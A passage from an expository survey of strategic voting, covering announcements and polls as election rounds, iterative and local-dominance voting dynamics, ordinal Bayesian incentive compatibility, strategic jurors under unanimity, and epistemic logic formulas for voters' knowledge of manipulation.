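Voters can make announcements too. In the film election, Sunil ranks *c*, *b*, *a* and does not know whether Leela ranks *a*, *b*, *c* (state *t*) or shares his ranking (state *u*). Ties go to *b*, then *a*, then *c*. He votes *b* for safety, and *b* wins in both states. Bakhtiari and colleagues point out that in *u* Leela has a reason to reveal her ranking. Once Sunil can rule out *t*, both voting *c* is an equilibrium, and it elects the film they both like best. In *t* she gains nothing by revealing her ranking, because Sunil would still vote *b*.

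The announcement in *u* also shows that conditional equilibria can appear and disappear. Before it, there was an equilibrium in which Sunil voted *b* and Leela voted for her favourite in each state. Afterwards, Sunil would rather join her in voting *c*. Both voting *c* in both states was not an equilibrium before the announcement, because Leela would have switched to *a* in *t*. The announcement rules out *t*, so both voting *c* becomes an equilibrium. But some equilibria that elect *b* remain, so the announcement makes a win for *c* possible without guaranteeing it.

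In the model, Sunil believes Leela, but in *t* she would gain by lying. If she told him that she ranked *c* first, and he then voted *c*, she could vote *a* and win the tie. A cautious Sunil should therefore ignore her claim and vote *b*.

A binding vote would solve this problem. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues distinguish revealing a preference from declaring a vote, which the voter cannot later change. If Leela publicly casts her vote for *c* first, Sunil can safely vote for *c* too. He can also infer that the state is *u*, because in *t* her vote for *c* would elect her last choice.

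### Polls as rounds of an election

In a 2004 paper, Samir Chopra, Eric Pacuit and Rohit Parikh studied what a voter must know before she votes strategically, using a logic with one operator for knowledge and another for strategising. They concluded, as Chopra reports in *Strategic Voting and Election Season Polls*, that a voter will not strategise unless she knows that she should and knows how to. They also suggested that opinion polls work like the first *n* − 1 stages of an *n*-stage election.

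*Introduction to Formal Epistemology* (Pacuit and Parikh, 2007) illustrates the idea with examples in which voters' true rankings stay fixed and each group may change its vote after every poll. In one, 100 voters form five groups and vote by plurality. A group switches to a candidate it prefers to the current winner if adding its votes to that candidate's current total would beat the winner's total.

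| Size | True ranking | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | *a d b c* | *a* | *a* | *d* | *a* |
| 30 | *b a c d* | *b* | *b* | *b* | *b* |
| 15 | *c b d a* | *c* | *b* | *b* | *b* |
| 8 | *d a b c* | *d* | *d* | *a* | *d* |
| 7 | *c a b d* | *c* | *c* | *a* | *a* |
| | **Winner** | *a* (40) | *b* (45) | *b* (45) | *a* (47) |

After stage 4, no group wants to switch again. The winner depends on how many polls precede the election. Candidate *a* wins with no polls, *b* wins with one or two, and *a* wins again with three or more. Since *a* is the Condorcet winner, holding one or two polls gives a worse result by that standard than holding none or at least three.

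The example supports the comparison between polls and rounds, but its groups know less than the paper's condition for strategising requires. They know the current votes but not the votes that will decide the next stage. At stage 3, three groups change their votes to stop *b*. Each would have succeeded if the others had kept their votes, but the largest group moves to *d* while the other two move to *a*, and *b* still wins.

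Votes may also never settle. In another of Pacuit and Parikh's examples, 40 voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, 30 rank *b*, *c*, *a* and 30 rank *c*, *a*, *b*. The votes at stage 8 match those at stage 2, so the cycle can repeat forever. In this cycle, one group moves to a candidate who has no votes, and another group joins it at the next stage. These moves break the switching rule used above, under which the groups would stop at stage 2 with *c* winning by 60 to 40.

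The switching rule can also produce a cycle if groups respond at the same time. In the earlier election where two voters could each defeat *a* by voting for the other's favourite, both switch after the first poll, so *a* still wins, and both switch back after the next. If only one of them responded to each poll, the first switch would defeat *a* and the votes would settle.

### Three ways to respond to repeated polls

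Reijngoud and Endriss let one voter at a time change her ballot. Everyone answers the first poll sincerely, and each voter then follows one of three policies:

- A *truth-teller* always submits her sincere ballot.
- A *strategist* submits a best response, meaning a ballot that no other ballot dominates given the latest poll. She keeps her current ballot if it is already one.
- A *k-pragmatist* moves her favourite among the *k* leading candidates to the top of her ballot and leaves the order of the others unchanged.

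If polls publish the order of the candidates and every voter is a truth-teller or a *k*-pragmatist, then under any positional scoring rule the votes settle after each pragmatist has changed her ballot at most once. When a pragmatist changes her ballot, no leading candidate loses points and no other candidate gains any. The set of *k* leaders therefore stays the same, so she has no reason to change her ballot again.

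Strategic voters may never stop changing their votes. In an example using Copeland's rule with ties broken alphabetically, one voter ranks the candidates *a*, *b*, *c* and the other ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Both see the majority graph, from which each can work out the other's ballot.

| Changes so far | Voter 1's ballot | Voter 2's ballot | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *a b c* | *c b a* | *a* |
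| 1 | *a b c* | *b c a* | *b* |
| 2 | *a c b* | *b c a* | *a* |
| 3 | *a c b* | *c b a* | *c* |
| 4 | *a b c* | *c b a* | *a* |

After four changes they are back where they started. Under plurality, by contrast, the votes of a mix of strategists and truth-tellers always eventually stop changing if polls publish the scores and each strategist who changes her vote switches to the candidate who will then win.

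Repeated polls can lead voters to elect a candidate even though they all prefer a particular other candidate. Suppose a rule excludes any candidate who is ranked below some other candidate on every ballot (a Pareto dominated candidate), then elects the alphabetically first of those left. Two voters have the preferences *b*, *c*, *a* and *c*, *a*, *b*. If both vote sincerely, the winner is *b*, the second voter's last choice. She cannot make *c* win, but she can make *a* win by ranking *a* first. The first voter cannot then prevent *a* from winning, even though both voters prefer *c* to *a*.

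Reijngoud and Endriss also simulated how often the Condorcet winner is elected after repeated polls. They generated 10,000 profiles with 50 voters, five candidates and a Condorcet winner. When all voters were 2-pragmatists or all were 3-pragmatists, polls significantly increased this frequency under plurality, the alternative vote and Bucklin, but not under Borda. The gains were larger for plurality and Bucklin, which had more room for improvement.

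For strategists under plurality, publishing the scores raised the frequency significantly, but publishing only the order of the candidates did not. When only the order was published, just 38 percent of the elections had settled after 10,000 rounds. A strategist who sees only the order may switch her vote because she wrongly thinks it could matter, or keep it because she cannot rule out that switching would make the outcome worse. In these simulations every ranking was equally likely, a standard benchmark that describes most real electorates poorly.

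### Polls that are accurate within a margin

In a large plurality election, a voter who treats the published poll scores as exact rarely has a reason to switch. If candidate *a* has 45 votes, *b* has 40 and *c* has 15, no single vote can change the winner. With at least three voters, there is even a Nash equilibrium in which everyone votes for the candidate they all like least, because no one can change the result alone. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) avoids such results by assuming that voters treat poll scores as accurate only within a margin.

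The version described earlier used a margin proportional to each score. Meir describes a simpler one, in which a voter with margin *r* considers a list of scores possible if each candidate's score is within *r* votes of the published one. A new vote *locally dominates* her current vote if it gives her a better winner for at least one possible list of scores and a worse winner for none. At a *voting equilibrium*, no voter has a vote that locally dominates her current one.

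Suppose one of *c*'s supporters ranks *c*, *b*, *a*, and ties go to *a*. Leaving out her own vote, the scores are 45, 40 and 14:

| Her margin *r* | Candidates who might win | Her vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | *a* | *c* |
| 3 to 15 | *a*, *b* | *b* |
| 16 or more | *a*, *b*, *c* | *c* |

With *r* = 3, she considers it possible that *a* and *b* have 42 votes each, where her vote would elect *b* instead of *a*. With *r* = 2, *b* can have at most 42 votes and *a* at least 43, so her vote could at most create a tie, which *a* would win. With *r* = 16, *c* might still win, so switching her vote away from *c* is risky.

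If all 15 of *c*'s supporters have a margin of 5, each eventually moves to whichever of *a* and *b* she prefers. If 11 of them prefer *b*, then *b* wins 51 to 49, in whatever order they move. If only 10 do, *a* and *b* tie at 50 and *a* wins the tie. The other voters keep voting for their favourites, because both *a* and *b* could still win. The model thus produces Duverger's law, the tendency of plurality votes to concentrate on two candidates.

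Meir and colleagues proved that local dominance leads quickly to an equilibrium if voters start by voting sincerely. A later theorem, which Meir reports, covers any starting votes, any order of individual moves and any mixture of margins. But if voters with different margins minimise their maximum regret instead of following local dominance, there may be no equilibrium.

In simulations, strategic moves first became more frequent as the margin grew, then less frequent. The more strategic moves there were, the better the winners tended to be, both by their Borda scores on the true rankings and by how often they were Condorcet winners.

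### When trust in a poll declines with distance

Surugue and Destercke extended the convergence theorem to voters who use their weighted nested sets of scores instead of a single sharp margin. These voters count a better winner as 1, the same winner as 0 and a worse winner as −1.

A fully pessimistic voter judges a switch by its worst effect in each set and takes the weighted average. Each set contains scores at which her vote makes no difference, so the worst effect is never above 0. The average can therefore reach 0 only if the switch does no harm in any set. She switches only if it meets this condition and might help. Such a switch is a local-dominance move, so the earlier theorem applies.

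Surugue and Destercke proved that votes also settle if voters take a weighted average of the worst and best effects in each set, with more than half the weight on the worst. Suppose a voter gives the worst effect weight 0.6 and the best 0.4, and the smallest of three sets has weight 0.5 while the larger two have 0.3 and 0.2. If a switch might help and cannot hurt in the smallest set, that set contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If it might help or hurt in the two larger sets, they contribute 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.1. The total is positive, so she switches even though she might end up worse off.

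Surugue and Destercke's ten-voter example, mentioned earlier, fails to prove that votes may never settle if voters treat all nearby scores as equally likely, because its first step contains an error. A voter who ranks *d*, *b*, *a*, *c* is supposed to switch from *d* to *a* when the scores are 2, 2, 3 and 3. The calculation counts the nearby scores 2, 3, 3 and 3 as both a gain and a loss, but there the switch replaces *b* with *a* as the winner, which is only a loss for her. She therefore has three gains and three losses, and no reason to switch.

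### What experiments on polls can measure

These models assume that people respond to polls in particular ways. Researchers can test these assumptions by showing people different poll results. Arnesen (2017) designed a survey experiment to look for feedback between polls, tracking an initial result's influence through several later polls.

The share of people who vote sincerely after one poll does not distinguish the models. In the example with scores of 45, 40 and 15, a truth-teller, a voter with a margin of 2 and a voter with a margin of 16 could all vote sincerely for *c*. An experimenter could distinguish the first two by showing the same people a closer poll. With scores of 45, 44 and 11, a voter with a margin of 2 who ranks *c*, *b*, *a* would switch to *b*, while a truth-teller would still vote for *c*.

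### False polls, private messages and lies to pollsters

All the results about public announcements assume that the announcement is true. In the first example, suppose the actual state is *g* and a pollster falsely announces that *a* is winning. Voter 3 then rules out *g*, concludes that voting *b* is safe, and votes *b*. This elects *a*, her last choice, whereas a sincere vote would have elected *c*, her favourite. A false announcement can lead voters to rule out the actual state, so a misreport that seems safe in every remaining state may still do harm.

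Respondents can also distort an honest poll by lying. In a nine-voter example from Pacuit and Parikh's lecture, four voters rank *a*, *c*, *b*, three rank *b*, *c*, *a* and two rank *c*, *a*, *b*. A sincere poll gives *a* four votes, *b* three and *c* two. If everyone then chooses between the two leaders, *a* beats *b* by 6 to 3. If one of *b*'s supporters instead tells the pollster that she will vote for *c*, the poll shows four votes for *a*, three for *c* and two for *b*. The voters then choose between *a* and *c*, and *c* wins by 5 to 4. Her lie gets her second choice elected instead of her last, and *c* is also the Condorcet winner.

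If polls work like rounds of an election, voters may have reason to misreport their preferences in the poll as well as on the ballot. Even with only two candidates, when no one gains by voting for the one they like less, respondents may want to influence who turns out to vote. In *Polls and Elections*, Luxen (2020) studies respondents' incentives in a large two-candidate election where voting takes effort.

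A private message requires a different model, because deleting a state would also remove it for voters who did not receive the message. Suppose someone secretly tells Sunil that Leela shares his ranking. The model needs two states with the same rankings, one in which Sunil has received the message and one in which he has not, and Leela cannot tell them apart. Bakhtiari and colleagues note that private messages and lies can both be modelled, but only with a more complex analysis.

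Private information can also make it harder for voters to coordinate. Myatt (2004), in *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, studies voters who want to unite behind one of two challengers to defeat a disliked incumbent. Each voter has only private evidence about how popular the challengers are. In many models of plurality elections, such voters coordinate completely, but in Myatt's they do so only partly, and both challengers keep some support.

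## Voters with probabilistic beliefs and private evidence

Economists usually describe a voter's uncertainty with probabilities, not just with a set of possibilities. In one branch of this work, voters are unsure how the others rank the candidates. In another, all voters want the same thing, such as a correct verdict, but each has private evidence about which decision is correct.

### Sincere voting as the best bet

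A partly informed voter can judge a ballot by its expected utility, which normally depends on how strongly she prefers one candidate to another. d'Aspremont and Peleg (1988), in *Ordinal Bayesian Incentive Compatible Representations of Committees*, introduced a condition that needs only her ranking. A rule is *ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible* (OBIC) for given beliefs if, when the others vote sincerely, no misreport gives a voter higher expected utility than her sincere ballot under any utilities that fit her ranking.

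OBIC has an equivalent definition that does not mention utilities. Let *T*ₖ be the set of a voter's *k* favourite candidates. The rule is OBIC if, for every voter, every ranking she might have and every *k*, the sincere ballot maximizes the probability that the winner is in *T*ₖ. If a misreport raised this probability, a voter who valued the candidates in *T*ₖ almost equally, and cared little for the rest, would gain by misreporting.

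d'Aspremont and Peleg proved that a rule is OBIC for all beliefs exactly when it is strategy-proof. If a voter can manipulate at some profile, she has a reason to misreport when she is certain of that profile. For a single belief, OBIC is a weaker condition. It still excludes every dominating manipulation if the belief gives each profile a positive probability, because such a misreport would raise her expected utility.

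### Why many rules pass under uniform beliefs

In *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, Majumdar and Sen (2004) proved that a large class of rules is OBIC when each voter thinks that all profiles of the others' rankings are equally likely. The rules in this class are neutral, meaning that they treat all candidates alike, and they satisfy elementary monotonicity, meaning that a winner still wins if one voter moves her up one place.

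The voter has no idea which candidates are strong, so by symmetry a candidate's chance of winning depends only on where she ranks that candidate on her ballot. By monotonicity, a higher place never lowers that chance. She therefore does best by ranking the candidates in order of preference. Positional scoring rules meet both conditions if ties are broken neutrally, for example by one voter's ranking.

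### Why the uniform case is fragile

The earlier three-voter plurality election, with ties broken in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, is also OBIC under uniform beliefs, although its tie-breaking is not neutral. Each of the other two voters is equally likely to put *a*, *b* or *c* first, which gives voter 3 these chances:

| Voter 3's vote | *a* wins | *b* wins | *c* wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
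| *b* | 3/9 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| *c* | 3/9 | 1/9 | 5/9 |

If she ranks *c*, *b*, *a*, voting *c* gives her favourite the best chance. But *a*, her last choice, is equally likely to win whether she votes *b* or *c*. Voting *b* instead of *c* prevents *a* from winning when the other two votes are *a* and *b*, but lets *a* win when they are *a* and *c*. Sincere voting is therefore safe for her only if the pair *a* and *c* is at least as likely as the pair *a* and *b*. By the same argument, if she ranks *b*, *c*, *a*, the pair *a* and *b* must be at least as likely as the pair *a* and *c*.

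If her beliefs about the others do not depend on her own ranking, both requirements hold only when the two pairs are equally likely. Suppose she thinks that each of the others votes *b* with probability 0.34, and *a* or *c* with probability 0.33 each. If her ranking is *c*, *b*, *a*, voting *b* lowers *a*'s chance from 33.3 to 32.7 percent, and she should vote *b* if she likes it nearly as much as *c*. *Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs* (Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen, 2015) derives an equality of the same kind from a two-voter example.

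Majumdar and Sen showed that almost all independent beliefs lead to this problem. Beliefs are independent if a voter learns nothing about the others' rankings from her own. Mishra (2014), in *A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms*, states their condition precisely. Beliefs are *generic* if no two different sets of profiles of the other voters have the same probability. The beliefs that fail this condition form a set of measure zero, but they include the uniform beliefs.

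**Theorem.** Suppose there are at least three candidates, and a resolute rule, defined for every profile, elects any candidate whom all voters rank first. If the rule is OBIC for some generic independent beliefs, it is dictatorial.

The example contains the first step of the argument. If two rankings have the same *k* candidates at the top in different orders, OBIC requires each ballot to be at least as likely as the other to elect one of those *k*, so the two probabilities must be equal. Under generic beliefs, they are equal only if both ballots elect one of the *k* at exactly the same profiles of the other voters' ballots. The order in which a voter ranks her top *k* candidates can never affect whether one of them wins. Plurality violates this, since voter 3's choice between *b* and *c* can decide whether *a* wins.

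The theorem requires three candidates. In Mishra's counterexample, three voters choose between two candidates, and the less popular candidate wins unless the vote is unanimous. If each voter prefers *a* with probability close to 0.6, a voter's favourite wins about 52 percent of the time if she votes sincerely and 48 percent if she does not. The rule is therefore OBIC for such beliefs, but it is not strategy-proof.

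*Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules* shows that, with two voters, some anonymous and Pareto optimal rules that use chance are OBIC for a generic independent belief without being random dictatorships, which pick a voter at random and elect her favourite. This result depends on fixing the belief. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs (2014)* considers rules that keep voters truthful as long as they think the others' rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever it is. Any such rule that also meets a very weak unanimity condition must be close to random dictatorship.

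### When a voter's own ranking is evidence about the others

Independence is a strong assumption. Halpern, Li and Procaccia (2023), in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, point out that in a large electorate, independent draws from a known distribution leave almost no uncertainty about vote shares. A voter who thinks a candidate could get anywhere from 45 to 55 percent of the vote therefore can't believe that votes are drawn this way. She may also think that others have reasoned as she has, and so take her own preference for a candidate as a sign that others share it.

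Correlation removes the problem in the three-voter election. Suppose voter 3 thinks that each of the others shares her favourite with probability 0.4 and supports each of the remaining two candidates with probability 0.3. If she ranks *c*, *b*, *a*, the probability that one of the others supports *a* and the other supports *c* is 0.24, while the probability that they split between *a* and *b* is 0.18. If she ranks *b*, *c*, *a*, these figures are reversed. Sincere voting is now best for both rankings, and remains best if her probabilities are slightly wrong.

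Bhargava and colleagues use a weak form of correlation. In their example, chess journalists vote on an award, and one of them ranks Carlsen first, then Kramnik, then Aronian. She must think it more likely that all the others rank Carlsen first than that they all rank Kramnik first, or all Aronian. She must also think it more likely that all the others have Carlsen and Kramnik as their top two, in either order, than that they all share any other top two. For every neutral and elementarily monotonic rule that elects a unanimous favourite, there are such beliefs, arbitrarily close to uniform, under which the rule is OBIC and remains so after any small change in the beliefs. They also proposed a necessary condition for this robustness, but Bose and Roy (2022), in a correction with the same title, gave a counterexample and a replacement condition.

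The beliefs in these possibility results are chosen to suit the rule. Halpern and colleagues instead fix plausible beliefs and ask which rules are OBIC under them. One of their models is the Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability is multiplied by a factor φ below 1 for each pair of candidates it orders differently from a common ranking. A voter may be sure that her own ranking is the common one, or may only treat it as evidence about it. Plurality is OBIC in both cases. More generally, it is OBIC whenever a voter thinks that, if her favourite and any given rival have two different scores between them and the other candidates' scores are fixed, her favourite is more likely to have the higher one.

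No other positional scoring rule does as well. With three candidates and φ of at most 0.988, each of them fails once there are enough voters, and Borda fails with any number of voters from two up. A two-voter Borda election with ties broken by lottery shows why. Voter 1 ranks *a*, *b*, *c*, takes this to be the common ranking, and sets φ at 1/2.

| Voter 2's ballot | Probability | Chance that *a* wins if voter 1 submits *a b c* | Chance that *a* wins if voter 1 submits *a c b* |
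|---|---|---|---|
| *a b c* | 8/21 | 1 | 1 |
| *a c b* | 4/21 | 1 | 1 |
| *b a c* | 4/21 | 1/2 | 1 |
| *b c a* | 2/21 | 0 | 1/3 |
| *c a b* | 2/21 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *c b a* | 1/21 | 1/3 | 0 |

Because voter 1 expects voter 2 to agree with her, she expects *b* to be the main rival to *a*. Putting *b* last raises *a*'s chance of winning from 78 to 84 percent. This wouldn't help her under plurality, which ignores everything below first place. Halpern and colleagues also computed results for Copeland and maximin with up to 50 voters and three values of φ. Both usually failed, although Copeland passed with an odd number of voters who were sure of their own ranking.

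This advantage of plurality does not appear in the immunity theorems, but it depends on the type of correlation. Majumdar and Sen (2021), in *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, require a rule to be OBIC for every belief in a large class of positively correlated beliefs. If the rule is also Pareto optimal, it must be dictatorial. Without Pareto optimality, the earlier status quo rule, which elects a candidate only if everyone ranks that candidate first, also meets the requirement.

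All these rules use only rankings. Semin Kim studied voters who have no advance reason to expect one candidate to do better than another. If the voters are symmetric too, some rule that also uses the strength of their preferences outperforms every rule based only on rankings and still gives them reason to be truthful.

### The jury theorem and its hidden assumption

In the second branch, voters agree about what they want but not about the facts. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers. Each juror is right with the same probability, above one half, and the jurors' errors are independent. The theorem, as Pivato summarises it, has two parts:

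- A majority vote is more reliable than any single juror, and larger juries are more reliable than smaller ones.
- As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1.

If each juror is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority in a jury of three is right 78 percent of the time and the majority in a jury of eleven 92 percent. Pivato notes that the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the number of voters grows if the average correlation between them becomes small, but not if everyone relies on the same few unreliable sources.

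The theorem also assumes that each juror votes for the answer her own evidence supports. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that this may be irrational even if all jurors want the correct verdict. A juror's vote matters only when it is decisive, and she can infer something about the others' evidence from its being decisive.

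Consider three jurors who think at first that guilt and innocence are equally likely. Each privately sees a piece of evidence that points to the truth with probability 0.7, independently of the others. They consider the two possible errors equally bad, so each wants to convict if guilt is more likely than not. If they could pool their evidence, they would reach these conclusions:

| Pieces of evidence pointing to guilt | Probability of guilt |
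|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 93% |

Now suppose that conviction requires a unanimous vote and any other result is an acquittal. One juror has seen evidence of innocence, and the other two vote as their evidence suggests. If either of them votes innocent, the defendant is acquitted however she votes, so her vote matters only if both vote guilty. In that case, two of the three pieces of evidence point to guilt, and by Bayes' rule the odds of guilt are (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) to (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 7 to 3. She should put the probability of guilt at 70 percent and vote guilty, against her own evidence.

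Under majority rule, her vote is decisive only if the others disagree with each other. Their evidence then cancels out, and her own leaves the probability of guilt at 30 percent, so she should vote innocent. Voting in line with one's own evidence is an equilibrium under majority rule but not under unanimity.

### Why unanimity can convict the innocent

If all three jurors ignored their evidence and voted guilty, the others' votes would tell a juror nothing, and one with evidence of innocence should vote innocent after all. In an equilibrium where all jurors behave alike, she therefore votes guilty only some of the time. Let *s* be the probability that she does so, and let *n* be the number of jurors. Jurors with evidence of guilt always vote guilty. For her to be indifferent, guilt and innocence must be equally likely when her vote is decisive:

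0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3*s*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7*s*)ⁿ⁻¹.

Solving for *s* gives the error rates under unanimity:

| Jurors | Guilty votes despite evidence of innocence | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 48% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% | 48% |
| very many | near 100% | 23% | 47% |

If jurors simply voted according to their evidence under a unanimity rule, a jury of three would convict an innocent defendant 2.7 percent of the time, and a jury of twelve would almost never do so. But Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, proved that unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that the risk of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with the size of the jury. This risk does not approach zero however large the jury becomes, which *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet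 Ellsberg* calls the "Jury Paradox."

Jurors in a small jury can avoid the problem by demanding more certainty before convicting. If they require 90 percent, the decisive juror's 70 percent probability of guilt is too low, and she should vote innocent. But if eleven of twelve pieces of evidence point to guilt, the probability of guilt is 99.98 percent. In a twelve-person jury, even a very cautious juror would therefore vote against her own evidence if she thought everyone else was voting according to theirs.

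Strategic voting is not always harmful. Pivato cites a 1998 theorem by Andrew McLennan, which says that any combination of strategies that gives the group its best chance of being right is an equilibrium. So if a group does best under its rule when members vote according to their evidence, no member gains by deviating. With three jurors, the best strategies under unanimity are right 70 percent of the time, no better than one juror alone, compared with 78 percent under majority rule.

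### Replies and laboratory evidence

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that this model omits two features of real juries. Many legal systems require unanimity to acquit as well as to convict, with a mistrial if the jury is divided, and jurors talk before they vote. The 1997 working paper of the same title gives conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium once the model includes either feature. Unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

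The three-juror case shows how mistrials help. Suppose a divided jury leads to a new trial with new jurors and new evidence, repeated until a jury agrees. If all jurors vote according to their evidence, the final verdict is right 93 percent of the time. A juror with evidence of innocence who faces two guilty votes should therefore vote innocent, because convicting has a 70 percent chance of being right and forcing a retrial has a 93 percent chance. But 63 percent of trials end without a verdict, and this calculation treats retrials as free.

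Discussion helps more directly. If jurors have the same standard of proof, they have no reason to mislead one another, so they can pool their evidence and all vote for the verdict it supports, whatever the voting rule. Pooling is less certain to work when some jurors are keener to convict than others, because a juror may then misreport her evidence to influence how the others vote.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in a laboratory experiment published in 2000, giving subjects private clues that were 70 percent accurate. Under unanimity and without discussion, subjects whose clue pointed to the equivalent of innocence voted guilty about 36 percent of the time in groups of three and 48 percent in groups of six. The theory predicts 31 and 65 percent. Many subjects did vote against their own evidence, but the rate rose less with group size than predicted.

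Under unanimity, the risk that a group of six convicts an innocent defendant falls from 19 to about 7 percent if jurors with evidence of innocence vote guilty 48 percent of the time instead of the predicted 65. In the experiment, unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, although the theory predicted the opposite for groups of six. The experiment supports the theory's account of how individual jurors vote better than its case against unanimity.

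### Choosing the rule so that truthful voting is rational

A designer can also choose a voting rule that makes it rational for voters to follow their own evidence. For a single yes-or-no question, such as a jury's verdict, a quota does this. Let *k* be the smallest number of pieces of evidence for guilt that justifies conviction, and let conviction require *k* guilty votes. If the other jurors follow their evidence, a juror's vote is decisive when exactly *k* − 1 of them vote guilty. In that case, she should vote guilty if her own evidence points to guilt, since that makes *k* pieces of evidence for guilt, and innocent otherwise, since there are only *k* − 1.

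With twelve jurors, even prior odds and 70 percent accuracy, the right quota is eight votes if conviction requires 90 percent certainty and nine if it requires 99 percent. Unanimity is right for the three jurors only if they require more than 70 but no more than 93 percent certainty. The designer has to know how accurate the evidence is, which is hard to establish in a real trial.

İrem Bozbay, Franz Dietrich and Hans Peters (2014) extended this approach to groups that decide several independent questions. In *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues*, Bozbay (2015) reports that there is always a rule under which truthful voting is an equilibrium and uses all of everyone's evidence. In most cases, this rule sets a quota for each question.

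Bozbay showed that this result nearly disappears when the questions are connected. In one of her examples, a panel must decide whether emissions are above a threshold (*q*) and whether a critical temperature change will occur (*p*), and *q* implies *p*. Such a link rules out one of the four combinations of answers. Her model relabels the propositions so that the excluded combination is "neither *p* nor *q*", and voters must report "both", "only *p*" or "only *q*". But a voter can have separate evidence against each proposition, which together supports the excluded combination. She then has to disregard part of her evidence, and may truthfully vote either "only *p*" or "only *q*".

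An efficient rule must reach the best decision whichever of these two votes she casts, so it must treat them alike. But when everyone in a large group votes "only *p*" because their evidence supports it, the group should accept only *p*, and the same holds for "only *q*". A rule that treats the two votes alike cannot do both. Bozbay proved that if voters want both answers to be right, no rule makes truthful voting efficient. If they care only about an action that requires both propositions to be true, such a rule exists in rare cases, and it accepts both propositions only if everyone votes for both.

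Quotas also assume that more guilty votes are always stronger evidence of guilt. *When consensus acquits* drops this assumption by allowing for judges who have been captured by an outside interest. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all twelve judges are captured and will vote guilty whatever the evidence, and that otherwise each judge votes according to their own evidence. With the same accuracy and prior odds as before, the probability of guilt is only 53 percent after a unanimous guilty vote but 99.98 percent after a vote of 11 to 1, because the dissent shows that the court is not captured. The best rule may therefore acquit when the vote for guilt is unanimous. According to the paper, the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, followed such a rule.

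### Small groups that plan together

Even in an equilibrium, a group of voters might gain by agreeing on a plan. Requiring that no group of any size can gain is often too strict, because voting games with partly informed voters may then have no equilibrium. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers groups of at most *k* members. It mainly applies the idea to schemes that pay people for honest reports, but also proposes it for voting.

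They define two versions. In the first, a plan succeeds if it raises somebody's expected utility and lowers nobody's, as judged before the members see their evidence. In the second, it must also not lower any member's expected utility after any evidence she might see.

The three-juror unanimity equilibrium shows the difference. It gives the right verdict 68 percent of the time. Suppose two jurors agree that one will always vote guilty and the other will vote according to her evidence, while the third continues as before. The verdict is then right 70 percent of the time, so the plan succeeds in the first version, where jurors commit themselves before they see the evidence. It fails in the second version, where they decide afterward, because if the juror who is to always vote guilty sees evidence of guilt, she estimates the chance of a correct verdict at 64 percent under the plan and 66 percent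 without it.

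## Logical languages and software for claims about voters' knowledge

The sentence "she knows that a misreport would help her" could mean that a voter has de re knowledge of manipulation or only de dicto knowledge. A formal language has a different formula for each meaning, so a writer has to choose between them. Such a language can also have a proof system, a set of axioms and rules for deriving the formulas that hold in every model. A computer can check whether a formula is true in a given finite model. Logicians have built several such languages for voting, including some that describe what voters want and know and others that describe the ballots they submit.

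### Knowledge of manipulation as a formula

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues start from statements of the form *a* ≻ᵢ *b*, meaning that voter *i* prefers *a* to *b*. Three voters and three candidates give 18 such statements. Longer formulas are built with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and Kᵢ ("voter *i* knows that"), and ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") can be defined from ¬ and ∧. The formula Kᵢφ is true in a state if φ is true in every state in voter *i*'s information set at that state.

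In the earlier film election, with Leela as voter 1 and Sunil as voter 2, K₂(*a* ≻₁ *c*) is true in state *s* and false in *t*. Leela cannot tell these states apart, so ¬K₁K₂(*a* ≻₁ *c*) is true in both.

Claims about manipulation also depend on the voting rule. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues therefore add statements of the form "voter *i* prefers the winner at profile *P* to the winner at profile *P*′". The truth of these statements can depend on the state, though they mistakenly write that it does not. Leela, for example, prefers *a* to *c* in state *t* and *c* to *a* in state *u*. The added statements are unnecessary once the rule is fixed. If *a* wins at *P* and *c* wins at *P*′, the new statement means the same as *a* ≻ᵢ *c*.

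The formulas become easier to read with three abbreviations:

- helpsᵢ(*q*): ballot *q* gives voter *i* a better winner than her sincere ballot would.
- hurtsᵢ(*q*): ballot *q* gives her a worse one.
- beatsᵢ(*q*, *x*): ballot *q* elects someone she prefers to candidate *x*.

Each abbreviation stands for a list of profiles joined by "or". In the first three-voter plurality election, helps₃(*bca*) stands for eight of the 216 profiles. In each, voter 3 ranks *c*, *b*, *a*, one of the other two voters puts *a* first, and the other puts *b* first.

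The symbol ⋁ with a subscript *q* means "for at least one ballot *q*". The four tests that need only a ranking then look like this:

| The voter has | Formula |
|---|---|
| de dicto knowledge of manipulation | Kᵢ ⋁_q helpsᵢ(*q*) |
| de re knowledge of manipulation | ⋁_q Kᵢ helpsᵢ(*q*) |
| a dominating manipulation | ⋁_q (Kᵢ ¬hurtsᵢ(*q*) ∧ ¬Kᵢ ¬helpsᵢ(*q*)) |
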